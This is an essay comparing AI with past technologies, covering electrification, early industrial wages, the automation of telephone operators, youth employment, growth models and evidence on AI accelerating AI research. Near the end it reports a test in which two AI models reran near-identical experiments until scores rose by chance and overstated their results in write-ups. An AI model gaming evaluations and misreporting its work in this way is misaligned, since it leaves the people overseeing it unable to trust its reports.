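Both sides in this debate accept that much depends on that condition. One side wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI begins to automate AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), reports that both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until developers build strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work. They also agree that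 such a system would not be normal if it were built and put into use soon.

They also agreed that AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, that its economic impact will be at least comparable to the internet's, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure advanced systems do what people intend. Both want developers to be open about their work and governments to watch for uncontrolled self-improvement. They therefore disagree mainly about how soon such powerful systems will exist and how quickly people could put them to use. We can learn something about the second question from the history of electricity, but almost nothing about the first.

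### Forecasts and results in 2026

By late 2026, some of the predictions could be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd, a writer on AI who had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, and from AI researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events).

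| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by the time they take a person, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
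| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI capability than most of the panel but still underestimated it. Forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Company leaders were fairly accurate, since what they promised within six months usually happened within six to eighteen. *AI 2027* was also fairly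 accurate, with events moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described.

These results count heavily against the view that AI's capabilities would improve slowly, but less against the normal-technology thesis. Most of the large errors were on tests whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between such tasks and the open-ended work that makes up much of a normal job. Forecasters were also right about GDP and employment, the two items in the table closest to a social outcome.

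Revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain, because it records what customers are willing to pay. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it shows the current pace and not a year's sales. Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144 to about 47 per cent, which is still very fast. But even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Customers may benefit by much more than they pay, or by less if they are still experimenting.

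Surveys of firms and workers show that AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share exceeds 60 per cent in computing and publishing. A firm that uses AI for one small task counts as much in these figures as a firm that uses it all day. Gallup's survey of employees, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent daily. The two surveys are compatible because large firms employ many people and some employees use AI without their employer's involvement.

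Todd's table puts the share of work tasks that AI helps with at 5.7 per cent about three years after the release of ChatGPT. The closest equivalent for electrification is electric motors' share of factory power capacity, which took about sixteen years to approach 5 per cent. AI has therefore spread faster so far, although helping with a task is a much weaker form of use than driving a machine.

Few companies can yet point to a clear financial result from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and the share had not grown. In that figure, a company whose profits rose slightly counts the same as one whose profits doubled. Real gains can also fail to show up in profit. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them all to cut prices, and their customers will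 get most of the benefit.

The flat share also fits the J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganisation before they see a return, but it would look the same if firms had bought AI and found little use for it. The history of electrification suggests looking at which firms improve first. If profits and output rise mainly at firms that have redesigned their work, AI is following the path David described. If they rise just as much at firms that have changed nothing else, AI may be removing the need for the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity.

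## Who gained and who lost when machines replaced skilled work?

An economy can become much more productive long before most of its workers earn more. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Many workers who lived through the first decades of industrialisation did not do well out of it, although British workers as a whole eventually did.

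### The Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The table below gives annual growth rates from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
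| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new industries needed machines and buildings, and their growing towns needed houses and roads. Employers could not easily use more workers instead. In his model, a 10 per cent fall in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use only about 2 per cent more labour for each unit of capital. Owners of capital could therefore charge more for it, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth.

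The high profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so a shift of income towards profits paid for more investment. Investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

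When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause largely disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up. The model also reproduces the timing of the turn, although Allen fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. This is good evidence that a shortage of capital could have caused the pause, but weaker evidence that it did, because war, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain also made food expensive in those decades.

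The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes these figures. He calculated that prices rose less than earlier researchers had thought, so real wages rose more, and that national income grew more slowly. By his figures, workers gained more from the industrial revolution than owners did. Allen replies that a price index combining the best parts of both sets of data is much closer to the older index, and that even Clark's data show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. He also thinks Clark overestimated income in 1801 by using rents from new leases, which are higher than average rents when prices are rising.

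In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts accepts that real wages lagged behind output but disputes that employers took a much larger share. The disagreement depends on which prices wages are compared with. Suppose cloth gets cheaper and bread gets more expensive. A mill owner compares wages with the price of cloth, so wages may take the same share of the mill's revenue as before. But workers who spend most of their pay on bread are no better off. Crafts finds that wages measured against the price of what workers produced kept pace with productivity in the medium term, and concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

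Allen's own figures partly support this. Measured in constant prices, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half. In the prices of the time, it fell only from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. So workers' living standards clearly lagged behind output, but how much of the difference went to their employers is less certain.

Hourly pay may have risen even less than the wages in these figures. If Voth is right that the working year grew by several hundred hours, some of the increase in earnings came from working longer.

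### The handloom weavers

A national average also doesn't show what happened in particular trades. Cotton-spinning machines spread from the 1770s and put hundreds of thousands of women who spun by hand out of work. But the machines also made yarn cheap and plentiful, and for decades no machine could weave it economically, so merchants needed many more people to weave at home on handlooms. By the usual estimates, which go back to the statistician G. H. Wood, Britain had about 184,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820.

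Cotton weavers' earnings collapsed while their numbers were still rising. A weaver earned on average more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in the early 1830s, though pay varied a lot by district and type of cloth. Prices fell too, but by much less, so weavers lost more than half their purchasing power in under thirty years.

This fall happened mainly because almost anyone could learn to weave plain cloth within weeks, so newcomers kept entering the trade, including soldiers home from the wars with France and migrants from Ireland. The power loom caused less of it, as Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, but Parliament rejected it in 1808, and unions were illegal until 1824.

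After 1820 the power loom removed any chance of recovery for handloom weavers. About 100,000 power looms were in use by 1833, and the number of handloom weavers fell to about 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850. The decline took a generation partly because manufacturers had less reason to buy power looms while poor families would weave the same cloth at home for very little. The factories mostly hired women and teenagers to tend the looms, so the men who had lost their work rarely got the new jobs.

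### What happened to telephone operators?

Historians cannot easily separate the power loom's effect on weavers from everything else that happened to them. The automation of American telephone exchanges is much better evidence, because it happened in different towns at different times. In 1920 operators still connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company and the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators in over half the network with mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial.

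In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched to dial telephones before 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. The timing of the switch was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. AT&T automated larger cities first, so the study allows for differences in population. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

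After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many changed their names when they married, so the researchers traced them using family trees that members of the public had compiled online. They compared the operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

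Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would otherwise have been. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Across all ages, those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so this figure uses each occupation's typical pay and misses pay cuts within an occupation. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that after a year, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and about a third had neither.

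Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. About as many of them had jobs as before. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.52 and in restaurant work by 0.81:

0.52 + 0.81 = 1.33 points, or nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

Feigenbaum and Gross think these jobs appeared because employers found new work for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a medical stenographer to take notes on patients. The dial telephone did not create the jobs by making other businesses more productive. It saved a typical business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and telephone charges usually went up.

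Later cohorts still suffered some harm. Restaurant work paid less than switchboard work, and the typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2 per cent. The estimate of no change in employment is imprecise. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, and the margin of error on total employment is about 0.8 points either way, so the study cannot quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. Employment did fall in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men, replaced fewer of the lost jobs.

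Newcomers could adapt because, unlike an operator of 35, they had not already spent years in the job, and because offices and restaurants still needed people. Switchboard work also made up only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs at any one time. Other employers would find it much harder to absorb people if a machine could also do secretarial work.

### Productivity or bargaining power?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that workers do not automatically share in the gains from new technology. They call the belief that higher productivity will eventually raise wages the "productivity bandwagon". An employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, which can be very different from average output per worker. A nearly automatic factory may produce an enormous amount per worker, yet its owner has no reason to hire more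 people or raise pay.

They think gains are shared only if inventors create new tasks for people as well as automating old ones, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the extra income. In their view, Britain met neither condition in the early nineteenth century but met both later. Railways created many new jobs, from engine drivers to booking clerks, and workers gained legal unions, factory laws and eventually the vote.

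The telephone study supports the part about new tasks, although those tasks came from employers in other industries, not from the inventors of the dial telephone. It offers little support for the part about bargaining power. AT&T had replaced its operators' independent unions with company unions in the early 1920s, and later cohorts of women found work without independent unions. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were somewhat more likely to get dial telephones before 1940, though this link is much weaker than the one with population. But the study mainly measures whether women had jobs, so bargaining power could still have affected how much those jobs paid.

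The British evidence is also mixed. Allen's model produces both the pause and the recovery without including unions or voters. Wages began to catch up in the 1840s, well before most working men could vote or unions had secure legal status. This suggests that capital and productivity did more than politics to start the recovery. After 1860, wages grew faster than output per worker, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's account better, but cheap American grain was raising living standards in the same years.

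It is also hard to judge in advance whether an invention will help workers. The spinning machine destroyed the skilled work of hand spinners but, for a generation, greatly expanded skilled work for weavers. Anyone assessing it in 1790 would have concluded that it was good for weavers, and would have been wrong within twenty years. This doesn't refute Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that societies can encourage inventions that help workers, but it makes their advice harder to follow.

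### The power to block machines

Workers with enough power might use it to block a machine instead of bargaining for a share of the proceeds. For centuries, craft guilds resisted machines that threatened their members' work, and rulers, fearing unrest, often supported them. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that Britain industrialised first because its guilds had weakened and its government had come to side with manufacturers, who brought in trade and tax revenue.

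The British government defended machines. In 1812 Parliament made destroying stocking frames a capital crime, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who were breaking machinery in the Midlands and the north. Where the authorities were less determined, resistance could work for a time. Farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in 1830, some landowners and magistrates sympathised with the labourers, and many farmers stopped using the machines for years.

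Allen has a different explanation for why Britain industrialised first. According to *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, he argues that people bought machines where labour was expensive and energy and capital were cheap. Britain had high wages and a lot of coal, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself sooner there than elsewhere. If he is right, manufacturers in a low-wage country would not have bought the same machine even if nobody had objected to it.

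The two explanations are compatible, since a machine has to be worth buying and its owner has to be allowed to use it. To tell which mattered more, we would need to compare regions with similar wages and fuel prices but different guilds, or the reverse. Comparing Britain with the rest of the world doesn't help, because Britain differed in both respects. Frey's argument seems more useful for explaining delays in particular trades than where the industrial revolution as a whole took place.

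Frey's history also complicates Acemoglu and Johnson's. A minimum wage or a legal union might have helped the handloom weavers claim a share of the gains. A guild strong enough to keep out the spinning machine would have protected hand spinners, but it would also have prevented the gains that later generations enjoyed. Both books treat workers' opposition as reasonable, because a pause of several decades could last the rest of someone's working life.

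### AI and young workers

The telephone study worked well because cities switched at different times. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once in November 2022, so researchers can't compare cities that got it at different times, as they could with Lowell and Lawrence. Many compare occupations instead. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several prominent studies combine employment records with measures of how much each occupation is exposed to AI or already uses it.

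Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The ratio gives their main result:

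0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 per cent lower than if both had grown at the same rate.

They found no similar gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly used it to help with work they still did themselves.

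Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjust for this, a similar estimate of the gap falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. It may also remove a separate influence, such as the pandemic's effect on students.

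Trends before ChatGPT also make the result harder to interpret. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and then declined relative to others. By November 2022 they were back at about their earlier level, so a simple return to normal does not explain why the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew about 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024, but in a national survey the difference was only about 2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. The result therefore seems more reliable for office work in large firms than for the whole economy.

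Studies elsewhere reach different conclusions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

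The French results are consistent with the American ones, because hiring changes much faster than total employment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 100 of them young, and each year 30 young people leave and 30 join. If the firm cuts its hiring of young people by 10 per cent, only 27 join. Youth employment falls by 3 per cent that year and total employment by 0.3 per cent, which would be hard to notice.

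The Canadian finding is a more serious challenge. If hiring fell in every kind of job, the most likely cause is a weak labour market, which usually hurts first-time job seekers most. AI could still have made things worse in exposed occupations, but the general decline is not evidence that it did. In the American data, by contrast, youth employment grew in the less exposed occupations. The difference between the countries may be real, since their firms may use AI to different degrees and their economies were not equally strong. Using the same measure of exposure, age group and outcome in all three countries would help researchers tell.

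AI seems at first to have reversed the pattern of the telephone exchanges, harming newcomers and sparing people who already had jobs. But the 19 per cent gap is about jobs in particular occupations, so the proper comparison is with the fall of 50 to 80 per cent in the number of young operators. Later cohorts avoided unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s because other occupations grew. Something similar has happened so far in the ADP data. The most exposed occupations had about 57 per cent of the young workers in 2022, so the overall change in youth employment was:

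0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10 ≈ −2 per cent.

Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, while employment in every older age group rose over the same period. The payroll figures do not show whether the young people who failed to get office jobs are the ones who took the other jobs, or how much less they earn.

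## Does the history of economic growth point to another acceleration?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, the telephone and the computer all spread in that time without changing the long-run rate much. Some researchers think advanced AI would speed up growth, as farming and industry once did. If they are right, judging by electricity would lead us to underestimate AI's effect.

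### Revolutionary technologies

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the digital computer usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. Garfinkel thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, and would also be revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most fields. The closest precedents would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people began to farm some 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution.

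In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, the technology think tank ITIF disagrees and doubts that AI will have even as much impact as electricity. It argues that AI developed step by step from ninety years of computing, and that almost every complex field still needs human oversight. AI's gradual origins are weak evidence that its impact will be small, because people also took thousands of years to domesticate crops. The need for oversight is a stronger objection, because Garfinkel's comparison with farming and industry applies only if AI can work without people in most fields.

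Economic historians also disagree about what made the Industrial Revolution special. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention", and that productivity did not grow fast in the short run. AI that could do research would be another such method, but if it followed this precedent, a large rise in growth could still take decades.

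### Hanson's three growth rates

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. A curve with three periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, matched the estimates well.

| Economy | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous economy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
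| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another jump of similar size followed, output would double in about two weeks:

6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days

6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days.

This forecast relies on only two past jumps, and on a doubling time that the world has never reached. Since 1950 the world economy has taken roughly 15 to 25 years to double. Hanson's figure of 6.3 years is for a fully industrial world, which on his curve we have not quite reached. If we use 15 years instead, the same reasoning gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months after the next jump. The pattern also doesn't explain why growth jumped, so by itself it gives no reason to expect the next jump to come from AI.

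### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, another economist, proposed a cause in 1993. His model assumes that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. It also assumes that for most of history people turned extra food into extra children, so that better technology led to a larger population and left incomes close to subsistence. Together these assumptions imply, for some constant k:

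growth rate of population = k × population

people added each year = k × population².

Each doubling of the population therefore takes half as long as the last. Suppose 100 million people take 1,000 years to become 200 million. They need 500 years to reach 400 million and 250 to reach 800 million, and even an endless series of doublings would fit into a limited time:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000 years.

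A population can't become infinite, so something must break the pattern first. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues noticed this in 1960. They projected the trend in world population since the birth of Jesus and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population by then was a little over 8 billion.

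Kremer also used something like a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa. A larger area could support more people, who should have had more ideas. By 1500, population density followed the order of land area, from Eurasia and Africa at the top to Flinders Island, where the people had died out. This is what the model predicts, but the comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

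### Why the loop stopped

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, people in country after country began to have smaller families as they grew richer. Fewer children died, schooling made each child more expensive, more women had paid work, and contraception improved. World population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

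People kept finding new ideas because a growing share of them became researchers, but each idea took more work to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The increase in researchers roughly offset the decline in what each one contributed, so economic growth in the richest countries stayed fairly steady.

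### Can the early data show a steady acceleration?

If growth had been accelerating for 10,000 years before families became smaller, that would be evidence that Kremer's loop is real and might start again. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little evidence of such an acceleration. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump after a long period with no clear trend fits the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration. Many of the early figures are close to guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

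Small errors can reverse the result. Kremer's population figures are 4 million for 10,000 BC, 170 million for AD 1 and 425 million for 1500. The table shows the effect of raising the AD 1 figure by 50%.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Growth speeds up with 170 million but slows down with 255 million. Other datasets offer less independent support than they seem to. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But it uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, who based them partly on Kremer's population figures.

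In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use. He argued that this only slightly weakens the case for continuous acceleration, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also thought that an account with three separate growth rates has an unfair advantage, since a curve with more adjustable numbers fits almost any data more closely.

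In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Roodman models the growth rate as proportional to output raised to a power B. Kremer's model has B = 1, but growth accelerates for any B above zero. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last (2^−0.55). But when he fitted his model to the years before 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He therefore takes seriously the idea that growth rises in separate jumps.

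Garfinkel seems right that the data before 1500 can't settle the dispute. But both accounts allow another acceleration, so the dispute matters less for AI than it might appear. Another acceleration depends on whether economic output can again produce more research, and prehistoric population figures are no evidence about that.

### How AI could restart the loop

A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, and prosperous societies have chosen to raise fewer children. A company could copy an AI researcher as soon as it had a computer to run the copy on, so it could increase its research effort by spending its income on more chips. AI researchers could also improve their own software, so that the same chips did more research. This would be faster than buying chips because it wouldn't require new chip factories or power stations.

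Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the software route with a standard equation for the production of ideas. If A is the level of AI technology and R is research effort, then:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A β above zero means ideas get harder to find as the technology improves, so growth slows if R stays fixed.

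Suppose improving A by 1 per cent increases research effort by η per cent. R is then proportional to A^η, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη − β). Growth accelerates if λη is greater than β and slows if it is smaller.

For example, suppose that after each doubling of A, the next doubling needs twice as much research, and that no effort is duplicated. If the better AI supplies 2.5 times as much research, the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 times as long. Doublings that began at 12 months would take 9.6 months, then 7.7. If it supplies only 1.6 times as much, the extra research doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last. Doublings that began at 12 months would then take 15 months, then almost 19.

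This version treats all research effort as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires AI both to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. If only the work per chip improves, research has to wait for the tasks that still need people, while a growing share of tasks alone would spread the same chips over more and more work.

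Tadepalli used recent trends to score the share of tasks and work per chip, on a scale where progress accelerates only if both scores exceed 1. The scores were 3.45 and 1.07, but the plausible range for each extends well below 1. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. That figure is best read as a sign of how little is known about the inputs. It ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations where work per chip improved most slowly to 85 per cent in the fifth where it improved fastest, and published estimates of that speed differ about tenfold.

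### Experiments, energy and tasks that resist automation

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, but they would also need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests that researchers and computing power can replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 means they are good substitutes).

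But realistic experiments cost more as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models a company could afford, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power, and progress would fade unless ideas became easier to find. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in a single year.

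Energy is a tighter limit on buying more chips than on improving software. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If that doubled every year while supply stayed the same, data centres would need nearly all of it within six years:

1.5 per cent × 2⁶ = 96 per cent.

More efficient chips and new power stations would postpone the limit, but power stations take years to build.

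Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would finish ten times faster. Better AI could not speed it up further until it could do some of the remaining tenth. Outside computing, that remainder might include growing cells or running a clinical trial, and firms and regulators would still need time to put the results to use.

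William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reply to such objections in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, which is dramatic but far from infinite growth. By their estimate, the research effort that AI could supply is growing more than twentyfold a year, through more computing power and better software, while human research effort grows by a few per cent. At that rate, AI effort that began at a thousandth of the human total would overtake it in about 2.3 years, or 4.6 years if AI effort grew only 4.5-fold a year. They accept that shortages of power and chips may slow the growth of computing, but think better software could keep adding research effort.

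Their reply shows that a large acceleration can happen despite a bottleneck, as the project that finishes ten times faster also illustrates. It is less convincing about how soon the acceleration would start. More copies of a model help only with work the model can do, so the twentyfold figure overstates the growth in useful research while there are important tasks the model cannot do.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

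The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

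This would be an example of the research loop, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. The scores also mainly cover well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds a clear acceleration since 2024 in several measures of AI capability, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

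The result still surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If each had supplied half of it and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

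(1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates about ten times after allowing for uncertainty in these steps and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. This agreement is weak evidence because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

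A doubled pace is not enough for runaway growth, which requires the pace to keep rising. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, Anthropic's progress will slow again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

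### Proving theorems and inventing training methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make such a contribution. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated their results. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

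AI did far better in mathematics that same year. OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

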